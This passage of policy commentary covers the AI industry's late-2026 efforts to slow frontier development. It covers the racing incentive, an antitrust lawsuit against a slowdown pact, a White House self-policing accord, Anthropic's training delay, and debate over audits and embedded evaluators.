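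A simple example shows why a company might promise on its own to accept embedded evaluators but not to slow down. Suppose two developers would each gain 60 if both slowed down and 40 if both raced. If only one slowed down, it would gain 10 and its rival 80. Each gains more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and gain 40. A penalty of 35 for racing would lead both to slow down, because a company that raced would then gain only 45 if its rival slowed down and 5 if it didn't. Embedded evaluators could reveal who was racing, but they could not impose the penalty.

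Companies usually enforce agreements with contracts, but a contract between competitors to produce less may be illegal. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei knew this and asked the government for an exemption from competition law, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. The subscribers argue that the essay and the other companies' public replies amounted to an unlawful agreement, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The subscribers don't object to each company slowing down by itself.

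Lawyers seem to think the companies can cooperate on safety but can't agree to slow down. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) cites the American law firm Vinson & Elkins, which considers it lawful to test safety jointly and share information about threats, but thinks an agreement to slow innovation is close to the core of what competition law forbids. Two former senior competition officials also say companies need no exemption to work together on safety.

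The lawsuit raises a real problem with bargains among the powerful. When the largest companies promise each other to offer customers less than competition would produce, they are acting as a cartel, even if they have good reasons. Customers and smaller rivals had no say in the agreement. Competition law lets them block it, and a government that wanted the slowdown could remove that obstacle by setting the limits itself, after a public debate.

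On 29 September Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI business signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism.

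Meta's position was closer to the White House's than to Amodei's. The plaintiffs did not accuse Meta of joining the September agreement, but it signed the accord, in which the companies agreed to supervise themselves without agreeing to slow down. All six could accept those terms because none of them gave up much to a rival. The accord is therefore easier to keep than a promise to slow down, but it is weaker evidence that rivals can agree to give up something significant.

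Development meanwhile got faster. METR's study found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, ETV Bharat reported on 6 November. Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November. We would expect this from the example of the two developers. A company can want everyone to slow down and still not want to do so alone, so the faster development doesn't show that anyone was insincere.

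On 30 November the companies tried again, this time asking for laws. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, describes their statements. Amodei called for risk assessments, independent audits, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one. He also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass humans. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

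Anthropic also took some steps alone. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments continued, which will recover some of the lost time. The company also bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on later models for 14 days, except on safety. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up about half the lead, so the delay was not merely symbolic, though it fell far short of the law Amodei wants.

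Amodei says that hiring also encourages restraint. Many people join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the same practices. Skilled researchers have this leverage because they are scarce. Axios also reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are too dangerous to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. But Claude already writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so these employees may be losing their leverage.

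David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. His objection is fairly strong against compulsory audits, which cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. It is weaker against a waiting period for frontier models, which would mostly delay the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made an objection that is harder to answer, Freedom Bunker reports. He argued that Amodei wants to give officials a switch that can turn off AI development but says nothing about who would restrain the officials. Splitting the authority would help. For example, an agency might be able to delay a release for 90 days but need a court's approval to ban it.

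Embedded evaluators had started work by the end of November, although Zvi doubts that they have as much access as employees, because the companies still want to protect their trade secrets. Congress had passed none of the laws the companies asked for. On 3 December the White House and the six signatories agreed on dates for carrying out the accord, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire its own external auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, by 31 December. By 31 January it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.
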